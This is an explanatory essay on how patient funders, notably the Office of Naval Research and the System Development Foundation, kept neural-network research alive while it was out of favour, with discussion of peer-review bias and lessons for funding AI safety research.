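# Patient funders of out-of-favour AI research, and whether their methods could protect AI safety research

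## What it means to fund research that is out of favour

A patient funder supports a line of research for many years without requiring early results. Most science funding lasts only a few years and is awarded by experts, whom the researcher must persuade again when the money runs out. This makes it hard to fund research that is out of favour, meaning research that most reviewers, hiring committees and funders of its day think unpromising. Neural networks and reinforcement learning, two techniques behind much of present-day artificial intelligence (AI), were each out of favour for years. A few bodies paid for them anyway: the US Office of Naval Research, a foundation that spent everything it had and closed, a Canadian research institute, two private foundations in Europe and the province of Alberta. Their history is useful to anyone who funds AI safety research (research on preventing serious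 harm from advanced AI systems, including loss of human control over them), since that field depends on a few donors.

### The two techniques

A neural network is a program made of simple connected units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by the strength, or "weight", of the connection it came through, adds up the results, and sends on a signal if the total is high enough. Anna Davour, in the Nobel Prize's *They used physics to find patterns in information* (2024), compares ordinary software to a recipe that a cook follows, whereas a neural network learns from examples. As Olazaran (1991) explains in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, the researcher collects examples of inputs with the right outputs, runs the network on them, and uses an algorithm to adjust the weights whenever the answer is wrong. The physicist John Hopfield's 1982 network had 30 units and 435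 connections, while a large language model today can have more than a trillion adjustable numbers. Research on neural networks was also called connectionism, and its main rival was symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate symbols according to explicit rules.

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from rewards that may arrive long after the actions that earned them. *A Brief History of Neural Nets and Deep Learning* (2016) informally describes the goal as learning "to make good decisions", where a program in a given situation has to choose an action. The delay is the hard part. A backgammon program that loses on its sixtieth move needs a way to work out which earlier moves caused the loss.

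### Twice out of favour

Neural networks were out of favour from roughly 1969 to the mid-1980s, and again from the mid-1990s to about 2012.

The first fall followed a burst of enthusiasm for the perceptron, an early neural network that Frank Rosenblatt developed in a university laboratory with US Navy money. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons*, a book of proofs about what perceptrons could not do. For example, a perceptron with one layer of adjustable weights cannot learn to answer yes only when exactly one of two inputs is on. Adding layers removes the limit, but nobody knew a good way to train the resulting networks, according to lecture slides from the University of Waterloo. Many researchers concluded that the whole approach was a dead end.

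How much the book itself did is disputed. The Open University notes that people often credit it with ending the perceptron's generous funding, but that the US government cut almost every kind of AI research in those years. Olazaran gave a more sociological explanation in a later article in *Social Studies of Science*, arguing that the accepted reading of the debate, that neural networks had to be abandoned, came out of the rise of symbolic AI, which had its own control over resources and authority. Papert himself, in The Daily Papert's *One AI or Many?*, wrote wryly of the "romantic story" in which the standard history had given him a part. The proofs were sound, but the opinion that networks with more layers would be no better went beyond them, and a funder in 1970 would have had to bet against that opinion.

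The drought ended thanks to several ideas, including Hopfield's network and, above all, backpropagation, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams set out in 1986. The procedure runs an example through the network, measures the error in the output, and works backwards layer by layer to calculate how a small change in each weight would affect that error. It then adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error and moves on to the next example. Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018) point out in *Neurons Spike Back* that Seppo Linnainmaa in 1970, Paul Werbos in 1974 and Yann LeCun in 1985 had already formulated the method. So backpropagation had existed for most of the time the field was out of favour. By February 1988, a time of heavy investment in neural networks, the trade paper *Computerworld* was running a piece on their "glamour and glitches", according to the Patrick J.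 McGovern Foundation's *Feb. 15, 1988*.

Neural networks fell out of favour a second time, with better reason than the first. A new technique, the support-vector machine, did very well on the small datasets of the 1990s, and its training was mathematically guaranteed to find the best solution. Training a neural network carries no such guarantee, because it can stop at a solution that is only better than those close to it. A reviewer who marked down neural-network papers in 1998 could therefore point to results that supported the decision. Cardon and colleagues date the worst years from 1995 to 2007, when institutional support became very rare and conferences turned papers away. One researcher told them that only five laboratories in the world could make the networks work at all. A writer in Communications of the ACM recalled the joke that the words "neural networks" in a title lowered a paper's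 chance of acceptance at NIPS, the field's own main conference.

Neural networks improved with larger datasets and faster chips. In 2009 researchers reported training networks up to 70 times faster on graphics processors. In 2012 Hinton's group entered the ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs into categories, and reached an error rate of 15.3% against 26.2% for the next entry. Most accounts end the second period there. Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose laboratory in Switzerland had kept working on neural networks, objects in his *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)* that networks of the same family had already won a traffic-sign recognition contest in 2011, with half the error rate of human beings. He has an interest in the matter, since his laboratory built the winning system, but he is right that neural networks had begun to win contests somewhat before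 opinion turned in 2012.

These dates do not match the usual dates of the "AI winters", periods when funding for and interest in AI, or one branch of it, fall sharply after high expectations. An archived copy of Wikipedia's *AI winter* gives 1974–1980 and 1987–1993 for the field as a whole. In 1988, funding and interest were falling for AI in general while neural networks were booming. A funder who watched only the total AI budget would have misjudged both the good and bad years for neural networks.

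### Patient, counter-cyclical and contrarian funders

Funders of out-of-favour research can be patient, counter-cyclical or contrarian. These are separate qualities, though admirers of a foundation that funded research that later succeeded tend to credit it with all three. A *patient* funder supports a line of research for many years without requiring early results. A *counter-cyclical* funder keeps up or raises its support when other funders withdraw. A *contrarian* funder seeks out ideas that most experts think unpromising.

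In an invented example, three foundations fund research on concrete that seals its own cracks. Alder has paid the same well-regarded laboratory for fifteen years without setting a deadline, but it cuts its grants in recessions like everybody else. Birch gives one-year grants to the laboratories that experts rank highest, and doubles its budget in recessions. Cedar looks for proposals that others have turned down, pays for eighteen months and never renews. Alder is only patient, Birch only counter-cyclical and Cedar only contrarian. Suppose a chemist has a method that the experts have written off and that needs ten years of work. Alder and Birch give her nothing, and Cedar stops paying after eighteen months. She needs a funder that is contrarian when it chooses her and patient afterwards, and also counter-cyclical if a recession comes during those ten years.

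Funders may withdraw because they have less money, as in a recession, or because they have changed their minds about the subject, and the word "cycle" blurs the two. A large endowment (a fund invested so that the returns pay for spending over many years) gives a foundation some protection against a recession, but none against its own trustees changing their minds. A funder can also look counter-cyclical without any courage, because it seldom reconsiders its grants and so keeps paying for a subject after fashion turns. Evidence of whether a funder held on because it had the money, because it believed in the idea, or because it did not reconsider would include whether it picked the idea before or after the idea fell out of favour, whether its spending rose as others' fell, and what else it was paying for at the time.

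### How the money reaches a scientist

Research money travels by several routes, and the person who has to be convinced differs from one to the next.

A mission agency, a government body with a practical job such as defence, can buy research by *contract*. The key person is usually a programme manager, who may not need anyone else to agree on the science. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) describes how DARPA, the US defence research agency, built up AI from 1962 by giving large sums to a few centres. One MIT project spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives, and for ten to fifteen years the leading researchers did not have to think about immediate applications. That freedom ended when the agency moved towards applied military work. Military money could also arrive with hardly any paperwork. In 1957 John McCarthy and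 Minsky started MIT's AI project on a spoken agreement with the director of a military-funded laboratory, who gave them a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine.

With a *peer-reviewed grant*, a panel of other scientists scores proposals and the agency funds those with the best scores. The standard example is the R01, the basic grant of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). It runs for a fixed term, after which the scientist may compete for another.

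A foundation's gift can depend on the judgement of one or two officers. In 1955 McCarthy asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for a summer of AI research at Dartmouth College. The two officers who handled the request, Warren Weaver and Robert Morison, were sceptical. Morison pressed for a wider group of participants, and the foundation then gave $7,500 despite his doubts. A panel that averaged its members' scores might well have rejected the request.

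A *salaried chair* pays a person with no particular project attached, often until retirement. Hopfield's career shows the value of one. His interests had drifted away from those of his fellow physicists at Princeton, and in 1980 he took a professorship in chemistry and biology at Caltech, where he had computers on which he could experiment freely. He published his network two years later. But a chair pays only the professor, and students, assistants and large machines usually need other funding.

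### Why peer review and short grants follow opinion

This is partly because agencies usually rank proposals by the simple average of the reviewers' scores, and novel ideas seldom get high marks from everyone (Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, *Choose Your Moments*, 2023). With five reviewers marking out of ten, a proposal that gets 10, 10, 9, 3 and 3 averages 7 and loses to one that gets five 8s, although three reviewers thought it outstanding. An out-of-favour idea nearly always gets high scores from some reviewers and low scores from more of them.

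Experiments suggest that individual reviewers also score cautiously. In *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2012) had 142 faculty members at a leading medical university evaluate 150 research proposals, which were assigned at random. An increase of one standard deviation in a proposal's novelty lowered its expected rank by 4.5 percentile points. Evaluators were also harsher in their own specialism, where a proposal dropped about 30 places out of 150, according to Times Higher Education's *Highly novel research proposals ‘being systematically rejected’*. In the experiment reported in *Peer review* (2022), which used mock comments on proposals, a proposal's risks predicted its scores more strongly than its strengths did.

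Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, followed 103,164 cycles of R01 and equivalent grants between 1980 and 2015 and measured risk in four ways, such as how far the work departed from the scientist's earlier research. On every measure, the riskiest tenth of grants won renewal less often than the safest tenth, by between 4 and 11 percentage points. But novel work won renewal more often. The study covers only proposals that had already been funded once, so the true penalty for risk may be larger. Risk was not assigned at random, so the study cannot prove that it caused the lower renewal rates.

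These findings are only indirect evidence about neural networks in 1998, which were an old idea with a bad record rather than a novel one. Of Azoulay and Greenblatt's four measures, the closest to that condition was how far a grant stood apart from what other investigators were studying, and it showed the smallest gap. Guthrie, Ghiga and Wooding (2018), in *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?*, reviewed 105 papers and concluded that peer review is probably biased against innovation, but they graded the evidence for this as only "suggestive". They found firmer evidence that reviewers disagree widely with one another and that their scores predict later performance weakly at best.

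Short grants make the problem worse because reviewers look at past publications at each renewal. If conferences refuse papers on a subject, as they did with neural networks, the researcher has fewer publications to show, which then looks like proof that the subject was unpromising. A scientist on three-year grants faces this test three times in a decade, compared with once on a ten-year grant. Scientists know this and choose safer projects. Azoulay and Greenblatt cite a survey of recipients of Fast Grants, an American scheme of quick awards, in which 78% said they would change their research programme significantly if funders' demands did not constrain them.

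Caution is defensible, because most unpopular ideas are unpopular for good reasons and an agency that spends tax money has to answer for its failures. Azoulay and Greenblatt accept that some extra scrutiny of risky work may be right, but suspect the penalty is too large, partly because patents cited the riskier grants more often once those grants had been renewed.

### Five questions for each funder

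Because neural networks eventually succeeded, people have written the history of those who funded them. Funders who were just as loyal to ideas that never recovered are much less well documented. A success story alone therefore cannot show that a funder had good judgement, but it can show how the funder managed to keep supporting the research. Five questions help to explain this.

1. *Where did the money come from?* A tax budget, a living donor's fortune and an endowment fail at different times and for different reasons.
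2. *How large was it beside the researcher's other income?* Cardon and colleagues write that the group around Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio had its "exclusive support" from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR). That is too strong: all three had salaries from universities or companies. A modest grant on top of a salary may still change what a person works on, but it is a different thing from a livelihood.
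3. *How long was it promised?* Ten one-year grants in a row add up to the same sum as one ten-year grant, but a researcher with the one-year grants can never safely take on a student for four years.
4. *Who decided?* One officer can back an idea that a panel would reject. One officer can also retire.
5. *How did it end?* The money may run out, the trustees may lose interest, the researcher may leave, or the field may recover and no longer need help. Only in the last case did the support last as long as the drought.

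## The Office of Naval Research and the San Diego neural network group

The Office of Naval Research (ONR) is the US Navy agency that funds outside scientists, most of them at universities. Congress founded it in 1946, four years before the National Science Foundation (NSF), the civilian agency for basic research. ONR funded neural network research in two separate periods. It supported Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, starting in 1957, and later a group at the University of California, San Diego, whose members published the best-known paper on backpropagation in 1986.

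### Small sums for key scientists

ONR had an early reputation for generosity. The science-policy writer David Dickson, whom Olazaran quotes, described postwar grants to universities with almost no conditions, which scientists in the early 1980s remembered fondly.

Olazaran interviewed two ONR officers who had funded this research. Marshall Yovits, who was responsible for Rosenblatt's funding in the late 1950s and early 1960s, said that the agency rarely supported big projects and preferred to help "key scientists" get their work going. Marvin Denicoff, who worked at ONR from the mid-1950s to the early 1980s and handled AI and related fields after Yovits left, put ONR's funds in the 1960s at the level of $40,000 or $50,000, when DARPA (then called ARPA) could spend hundreds of thousands or even millions. The AI share of DARPA's project at MIT was at least fifteen times ONR's level.

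An officer who spends $50,000 at a time can risk being wrong and can also fund rival approaches. According to the National Research Council's *Developments in Artificial Intelligence* (1999), ONR was one of the main funders of the business school at Carnegie Tech, where Herbert Simon and Allen Newell wrote programs that solved logic problems by rules of thumb. Their approach, symbolic AI, later displaced neural networks. ONR was therefore funding both approaches in the late 1950s, so its support for Rosenblatt does not show that it expected his to succeed over the other.

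The officers also had some latitude in whom they worked with. Rosenblatt never received a security clearance because he had taken part in a peace movement during the Korean War. Yovits remembered strong anti-communist feeling in that period, when people lost clearances for being "left-wingers", but he found that ONR could still work with Rosenblatt.

### The perceptron contracts

Rosenblatt wrote at the time that the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, New York, had run the perceptron project internally for over a year before the Navy began supporting it. According to his *Principles of Neurodynamics* (1962), ONR's Information Systems Branch supported the Buffalo work from July 1957 and a second programme at Cornell University's main campus in Ithaca from September 1959. An Air Force centre also assisted with the machine, and the Atomic Energy Commission lent computer time.

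The machine, the Mark I, had a grid of 400 light sensors. Each sensor sent its signal through fixed connections to a middle layer of "association units", which sent signals through connections with adjustable weights to the "response units" that gave the answer. A response unit fired if the weighted sum of the signals reaching it was at least as large as a set threshold. To train the machine, the experimenter showed it a pattern. If a response unit did not fire when it should have, the weights from the active association units went up a little. If it fired when it should not have, those weights went down. If it was right, nothing changed. The procedure was attractive because it was proven to find, in a finite number of steps, weights that solved the problem, if any such weights existed.

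Training can find the right weights only if they exist, and none exist for a response unit that is connected directly to two inputs and must fire when exactly one of them is on. Suppose the weights are w₁ and w₂ and the threshold is θ. For the unit to fire when either input is on alone, w₁ and w₂ must each be at least θ. For it to stay silent when both are off, θ must be greater than zero. But then w₁ + w₂ is at least 2θ, which is more than θ, so the unit also fires when both inputs are on.

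With an extra layer, one middle unit can fire when at least one input is on, and another when both are. The response unit then fires if the first middle unit is on and the second is off. A person can work this out on paper, but the machine had no good way to learn it, because the experimenter knows what the response unit should have done but not what the middle units should have done. Rosenblatt understood this problem well, and his 1962 book, which ONR paid for, has a section on "back-propagating" corrections. His method was not the one that succeeded in 1986. His units were either on or off, and the preceding section of the book argues that the corrections have to be partly random.

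ONR and Rosenblatt announced the project in Washington in July 1958. They simulated a perceptron on the Weather Bureau's $2 million IBM computer and showed it squares placed at random on the left or right of a field. It named the correct side in 97 of 100 trials. The test was easy because the perceptron judged patterns by how much they overlapped on its grid. It could learn left from right, but it could not have told squares from triangles of similar size scattered over both sides. The *New York Times* nevertheless reported that the Navy expected the machine to walk, talk, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. An Oklahoma newspaper wrote of a Frankenstein monster. Rosenblatt complained in his book that the press had behaved like "a pack of happy bloodhounds".

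Yovits did not regret the publicity. He told Olazaran that a government agency has to let people know what it is doing if it wants more support. He also complained that people at MIT had criticised both Rosenblatt and ONR for not being scientific enough. The officer was free to choose what to fund, but he had to defend his choices to the public, and the way he did it gave the perceptron's critics something to attack.

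### What became of the money when opinion turned

The evidence on when the Navy stopped funding perceptron research appears to conflict. O'Connor (2022), in *Undercover Algorithm*, found a handwritten memo of 11 March 1963 in the declassified files of the CIA's photographic interpretation centre. In it the director, who wanted machines to help his staff search satellite film, alluded to the Navy's withdrawal of perceptron funding and asked whether his centre should support the device. But the title page of Rosenblatt (1963), *Collected Technical Papers*, dated four months later, carries an ONR contract number and an NSF grant number. Cornell University's *Final Summary Report on Contract Nonr 401-40*, which Rosenblatt submitted in March 1971, names ONR as the programme's main supporter since 1959 and covers the work up to 1970.

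The memo most likely concerned Buffalo. The two sites had separate contracts, and the Buffalo laboratory helped the CIA centre from about 1963. That work did not last either. In January 1966 the centre awarded a new contract for automatic target recognition that left out the perceptron, and in 1967 the Mark I went to the Smithsonian. The Navy kept funding Ithaca after the other main American groups had left the field. Bernard Widrow at Stanford had turned to antennas and telephone systems, and the Stanford Research Institute gave up neural networks when its funding ran out in 1966. The Navy's funding also continued after *Perceptrons* was published in 1969.

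The contract at Ithaca ran for eleven years under a single number. Rosenblatt's final report doesn't give the sums or how often the Navy had to renew it. At a memorial in 1971, his colleague Richard O'Brien said that Rosenblatt had received "hundreds of thousands of dollars a year" only a few years before. This is hard to reconcile with Denicoff's $40,000 or $50,000, unless O'Brien was counting every agency, or Denicoff meant a typical grant and Rosenblatt's was larger. Neither figure is reliable to better than an order of magnitude, since O'Brien was speaking at a memorial and Denicoff from memory some twenty years later.

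Rosenblatt wanted to build large machines, but ONR, DARPA and the NSF all declined to fund them on the scale he needed. Yovits thought a large machine would have been pointless with the electronics of the day. Denicoff said that in any funding programme, 80 or 90 per cent of the progress comes within a few years, after which the money moves to newer subjects and somebody always says that one more year would have been enough. Olazaran concluded that ONR refused the larger perceptron projects partly because it did not believe in them.

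The refusal looks less complete in the final report, where Rosenblatt listed the Tobermory among the programme's main achievements. This was a "large-scale" perceptron for speech, named after a talking cat in a short story by Saki. It could learn to tell apart arbitrary pairs of syllables, and it did reasonably well with speakers it had not heard before. O'Brien recalled that Rosenblatt had wanted a much more ambitious machine, one that would see a mouse run across the room as well as hear it squeak, and announce that it was a mouse.

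The same report shows that the contract did not confine him to perceptrons. It covers brain surgery on cats, the behaviour of rats that had been given extracts from the brains of trained rats, and a method of improving colour measurements in astronomy. The NSF and the NIH paid for part of the animal work. Even so, the Navy seems to have been funding him more than any particular subject, and the contract continued after Denicoff replaced Yovits as the officer responsible for it.

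The Mansfield Amendment to the Pentagon's budget for 1970 probably ended Rosenblatt's funding. It limited military research money to work directly relevant to a military need, and O'Brien said that the grants then "melted like summer snow". Dickson traced the squeeze on science budgets back to 1965, so the amendment sped up cuts that had already begun. Rosenblatt died in a sailing accident in July 1971, on his 43rd birthday.

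ONR's funding produced twelve doctoral theses, a body of theorems and two remarkable machines, but no lasting field. One laboratory on a modest contract could keep working, but it could not win an argument against three or four richly funded ones. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block reviewed *Perceptrons* in 1970 and rightly objected that the book dealt mostly with the simplest networks and that the potential of the rest was "still mostly unexplored", but his objection made no difference.

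Yovits doubted that a larger grant would have changed this, because the hardware did not exist. He was surely right about practical applications, which had to wait until the 2010s. But backpropagation, which revived the field in 1986, needed no large machine. Its mathematics had already been written down in Rosenblatt's lifetime, and the San Diego group showed its power on tiny networks. More theorists might have helped Rosenblatt more than the bigger perceptrons he was asking for.

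### Psychologists in San Diego

The second episode began with the question of why people recognise a letter faster inside a word than in a string of random letters, and why they read the same ambiguous strokes as one letter in one word and a different letter in another. Symbolic models had trouble explaining this because they required the reader to identify each letter before using any knowledge of words. David Rumelhart, a mathematical psychologist at San Diego, and James McClelland, an experimental psychologist who arrived there in 1974, found over coffee that they were both trying to model the effect. Together they built a network in which units for letters and units for words influenced one another while the reading was still going on.

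The fullest account of who paid for this comes from the Golden Goose Award, an American prize for federally funded research whose importance became clear only later. Rumelhart, McClelland and Geoffrey Hinton received it in 2024. In the late 1970s Rumelhart and McClelland each had an NSF grant for the work on letters and words. At about the same time Don Norman, the senior scientist in their laboratory, got money from the private Sloan Foundation to bring together young researchers from computer science, physics and neuroscience.

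The Sloan money brought in Hinton, a young man who had finished a doctorate in AI and dropped out of academic life. San Diego turned down his application at first, then rang with an offer within two hours of his accepting a post elsewhere. He was a visiting scholar there from 1978 to 1980 and came back for six months in 1982, when the three men planned a book. This was perhaps the best bargain of all the grants in this history, because it paid for only a temporary job but put him in a group that welcomed his unfashionable interests.

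ONR's support is harder to date. The Golden Goose account places it in the middle to late 1980s, alongside support from an unnamed private foundation. This was very probably the System Development Foundation, which made a grant to Hinton. *From Brain to Machine* (2024), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, says that the NSF and ONR were both funding the three researchers in the late 1970s and early 1980s. The Golden Goose account also lists the NIH among the federal funders but does not describe its share. Neither account gives the size or length of any of these grants, or names the ONR programme that paid. In all, three federal agencies and at least two private foundations funded the work, and on either dating the NSF and Sloan were among the first.

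### What the money produced

The group published the two volumes of *Parallel Distributed Processing* in 1986, with Rumelhart and McClelland as editors. Hinton was going to be the third editor, but he withdrew in 1985 because he thought another kind of network, the Boltzmann machine, was the future. He later called this a big mistake. Parallel distributed processing is the theory that many simple units work at the same time, that knowledge lies in the strengths of the connections between them, and that the network reconstructs a memory rather than fetching it as a computer fetches a stored file. Hinton's main addition was to represent a word as a pattern of activity across many units, each of which also takes part in other patterns, instead of having one unit stand for one letter or word. Other researchers have cited the volumes more than 30,000 times.

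The paper on backpropagation appeared in *Nature* the same year. In the Stanford article, McClelland says that Hinton suggested treating the network's total error as a single quantity to minimise, and that Rumelhart then derived the procedure for minimising it.

Rosenblatt's machine could not have used that procedure because its units were either on or off. A slight change in one weight usually had no effect on such a unit and occasionally flipped it completely, so there was no slope to follow downhill. The 1986 networks used units whose output rises smoothly with their input, so a slight change in any weight, even one deep inside the network, produces a slight, calculable change in the error. The correction a middle unit receives depends on the strength of its connections to the faulty outputs. Other things being equal, a middle unit joined to a faulty output by a connection of strength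 2 receives twice the correction of one joined by a connection of strength 1. The procedure can therefore correct middle units even though nobody knows what their right output is, which the experimenter of 1958 could not do.

McClelland thinks the demonstrations impressed people more than the method itself, which others had also found. Rumelhart and Hinton showed that the method worked on the sort of problem that Minsky and Papert had used to argue against neural networks. For a while its inventors expected it to work on everything. "And we were a bit puzzled about why it didn't solve everything," Hinton recalled.

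### Was ONR patient by design?

ONR funded Rosenblatt for thirteen years, continuing after most experts had written off his subject, which counts as patience by the definition used here. But very little of that support looks planned, so the two episodes should not be read as one long bet. Denicoff's view that money does most of its good in the first few years is almost the opposite of a patient funder's. ONR's support never grew when others withdrew, so it was not counter-cyclical. It was not contrarian at the outset either, because in 1957 neural networks were new and exciting and the Navy was happy to hold a press conference about them. The simplest reading is that Rosenblatt's contract was small, ONR usually backed scientists and left them alone, and nobody had a pressing reason to stop until Congress gave them one. A habit of leaving scientists alone is still useful to a researcher who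 is out of favour, and it may be easier for a funder to copy than foresight.

The NSF and ONR funded the San Diego group to model how people perceive and think. McClelland told Stanford HAI that he "was never thinking about building an AI", and according to the article the agencies did not expect one either. Rosenblatt had made a similar complaint about his critics twenty years earlier, insisting that a perceptron was "first and foremost a brain model" and that engineers were judging it as something else.

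This also helps to explain why the NSF paid for neural networks in the late 1970s, before their revival, even though it relies on peer review, which tends to work against ideas that are out of favour. A reviewer could support Rumelhart's or McClelland's proposal without believing that neural networks were the way to build intelligent machines, as long as they accepted that the perception of letters was a respectable subject, with experiments against which to check a model. This is an inference from what the grants were for, and the reviewers may have had other reasons. But it suggests that an idea out of favour in one discipline can survive on ordinary funding for a neighbouring one.

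Neither account credits ONR with any part in the second period when neural networks were out of favour, from the mid-1990s to 2012. But McClelland continued to use them to model the mind, including how children come to understand the physical world, while AI conferences were rejecting papers on them.

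## The System Development Foundation, which spent everything and closed

The unnamed private foundation that supported the San Diego group in the 1980s was almost certainly the System Development Foundation of Palo Alto, California. Stanford University Libraries' *Guide to the System Development Foundation (Palo Alto, Calif.) Records, 1957-1993* (1993) lists both volumes of *Parallel Distributed Processing* among the products of a grant to Don Norman and David Rumelhart. Geoffrey Hinton had a separate grant. The foundation was a *spend-down foundation*, one that plans to give away all its money by a set date and close. It made grants for only about seven years, from 1981 to 1988, and then closed as its trustees had intended.

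### How a defence contractor became a foundation

Stanford University Libraries' *System Development Foundation (Palo Alto, Calif.) Records* traces the foundation's money back to the US Air Force. In the 1950s the RAND Corporation, a non-profit think tank that worked for the government, built computer simulations for training air-traffic controllers. New trainees did better than experienced people who had gone through the Air Force's own programme, and the Air Force paid for more. The work soon outgrew RAND, which in November 1956 made the division responsible into an independent non-profit, the System Development Corporation (SDC). So few companies could write software at the time that the Air Force gave SDC its contracts without open competition.

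That privilege ended in 1966, when the Air Force began to require competitive bids. SDC's trustees decided the business could make a profit, and by 1969 they were ready to turn it into an ordinary company. The Air Force, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS, the US tax authority) and California's Attorney General all had reservations. SDC had paid no tax for more than ten years and had grown on contracts it never had to bid for, so the public had in effect paid for a company that shareholders would own. Rival software firms lobbied against the change, and SDC tried to placate them by releasing the main research results and programs from its non-profit years.

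The compromise of July 1969 split SDC in two. The non-profit kept its tax exemption and trustees and was renamed the System Development Foundation. It transferred its facilities, operations and contracts to a new for-profit company, which kept the old name, and received most of that company's shares in return. The parties valued the company at $8 million. The foundation agreed to pay the US Treasury half of that as a "voluntary contribution". It borrowed the first $2 million from the company to pay at once, and would pay the other $2 million when it sold its shares. The rest of the proceeds from the sale would go to tax-exempt institutions for research in the fields where the old SDC had worked, so the foundation had no money for grants at first.

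### Eleven years without cash

The trustees meant to raise the money by selling shares to the public. They set the first sale for 19 December 1972. The day before, President Nixon announced that the United States would resume bombing Hanoi, the stock market slid, and the sale fell through. Bad markets also stopped attempts in 1973 and 1976.

The Treasury became uneasy because it had not received its second $2 million or seen any grants, and the IRS again questioned whether the old SDC had deserved its tax exemption in its last years. To prove they meant to give the money away, the trustees in 1974 gave 50,000 shares each to Stanford, the University of California at Berkeley, the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) and RAND. The recipients could not sell the shares on the open market, and the shares paid almost no dividends. Stanford moved money around internally so that it could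 spend the value of the gift at once, while the others had to wait for a buyer.

By the end of the 1970s the trustees no longer wanted to wait for a good market, and they also had to distribute the funds within a limited time. Lehman Brothers, an investment group, was willing to buy their shares and take on the risk. The Attorney General refused to approve the deal, pointing out that Lehman had recommended that SDC go commercial when it was a consultant in the 1960s. In December 1980 the foundation sold its controlling interest to the Burroughs Corporation, a computer manufacturer. Library Systems Newsletter's *Systems Development Foundation expands assets* (1982) put the gain at more than $60 million.

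The delay probably made the foundation more useful. The Treasury's share was fixed at $4 million in 1969, so all the later growth in the company's value went to research, and that growth was large even after the inflation of the 1970s. If the 1972 sale had gone ahead, the trustees might well have spent a smaller sum before Hinton had finished his doctorate. The foundation had money to spend in 1981 because three share sales and a private deal had failed, not because of foresight.

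### Looking for work that others would not pay for

The trustees hired Charles S. Smith from the US Department of Energy as Director of Programs. Ralph Tyler, the board's president, had already begun asking contacts around the country to suggest people the foundation might support.

Smith's first job was to find out what other funders were doing, because the trustees wanted to complement existing funding rather than compete with it. He organised seminars at which invited experts described the current research in each field and who was paying for it. His office kept files on the NSF, ONR's cognitive science programme and individual researchers, including John Hopfield.

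In December 1981 the trustees issued guidelines, which they later formalised into eight fields. The fields, which stayed the same until the foundation closed, were the principles of information science, computational linguistics and speech, symbolic mathematics, robotics, non-von Neumann computation, neuroscience, the interface between people and machines, and computer music. In a conventional, or von Neumann, computer, a processor fetches instructions and data from a separate memory and works through them in order. Neural networks do not separate processing from memory, so a proposal on them could qualify as non-von Neumann computation, or as neuroscience, without anyone having to agree that it was promising AI, as at the NSF.

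Smith then looked for proposals. Contact usually began with a recommendation from somebody who knew the foundation. The researcher sent a short proposal with some earlier papers, and if it fitted the eight fields, the staff sent it to outside experts for confidential review. Smith or a reviewer sometimes visited the laboratory, and Smith often helped researchers state their questions and goals more clearly. The staff then summarised the reviews for the trustees, who decided at quarterly meetings. The trustees could fund part of a proposal or attach conditions, and occasionally they made a small grant to develop a larger proposal.

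A letter of January 1982 records one of these approaches. Smith and a trustee, Augustus Kinzel, had visited Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, who had turned to studying the brain. The Salk Institute (1982), where Crick worked, then sent Smith a five-year proposal for research on a computational approach to the higher nervous system. The institute argued that the work was novel, that government cuts left it little chance of public money, and that very few American foundations could appreciate its importance. The letter shows that applicants understood what the foundation was looking for, although any applicant had reason to make these claims and Crick, a Nobel laureate, was hardly a neglected researcher.

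For the first year the trustees insisted on seeing every document about every proposal. By December 1982 they had given up, because there was too much paper and the material was too technical for them. After that they relied on the reviewers' recommendations and the staff's summaries, which left much of the judgement to Smith and the experts he consulted.

Outside review tends to work against research that is out of favour, yet the foundation used it for everything. It seems to have avoided the problem through what it did before and after the review. Smith had often picked the researcher before any reviewer saw the proposal, partly because the researcher was neglected. After the review, the trustees looked beyond quality and wanted to fund important projects that seemed unlikely to get money elsewhere. When a proposal did have a chance elsewhere, Smith sometimes helped the researcher rewrite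 it for the NSF or the Department of Defense. Poor prospects with other funders, which would have been a warning sign to most agencies, counted in a proposal's favour as long as the experts thought the work was good.

The trustees hesitated to give another grant to a researcher who already had many projects, but they were more willing if the money would free the researcher from university duties.

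The foundation turned down far more than it funded. Its proposals and grants appear to be numbered in a single series, which passed 1,000, and Stanford University Libraries list files for just over 110 grants. That suggests a success rate of about one in nine, although many of the rejected requests were appeals for charity that had nothing to do with the eight fields. The method's reliance on personal recommendation was a weakness, because a good researcher whom nobody in Smith's circle knew was unlikely to get a call.

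### Hinton's $350,000

The best-known story about the foundation comes from a profile of neural network researchers in the *Chronicle of Higher Education*, which Slashdot's *The Believers* (2015) quotes. One night in the 1980s Smith, a stranger to Hinton, telephoned him. Smith said he had been reading Hinton's papers and wanted to fund speculative research, particularly the kind that either would not work at all or "won't work for a long time". Hinton received $350,000.

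The story has probably become more dramatic with retelling. In the profile, Smith says he works for the System Development Corporation, which by then belonged to Burroughs, and the profile describes his employer as a subsidiary of RAND, a tie that ended in 1956. The remark about research that won't work also goes further than the trustees' policy, which was to find important work that others would not fund. Still, the story fits the policy well enough to be believable, and few programme officers would begin a conversation by telling a scientist they expected him to fail.

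Hinton's grant was modest. The correspondence about it begins in 1982, four years before the backpropagation paper, and the files on the last of its three parts run from 1985 to 1987. If the $350,000 covered all three parts, it came to about $70,000 a year. Prices had roughly tripled since the mid-1960s, so this was worth about half of the $40,000 or $50,000 that Marvin Denicoff remembered as ONR's usual level, assuming he meant yearly sums.

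Hinton's grant was more unusual for its length than its size. Its third part came after Smith resigned as director in 1984. Support that depends on one enthusiastic officer often ends when the officer leaves, but this grant continued.

Besides Hinton, the foundation supported Norman and Rumelhart at San Diego, the neural network researcher David Zipser, and Terrence Sejnowski, who worked with Hinton on the Boltzmann machine. It therefore paid for a small community whose members could follow and criticise one another's work, something Frank Rosenblatt had mostly lacked in his last years.

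The foundation deserves credit for choosing Hinton before neural networks were fashionable again and continuing to pay him until they were. The person who posted the profile on Slashdot went too far in suggesting that the field might have died without Smith's call, since the San Diego group had other funders and other people also invented backpropagation.

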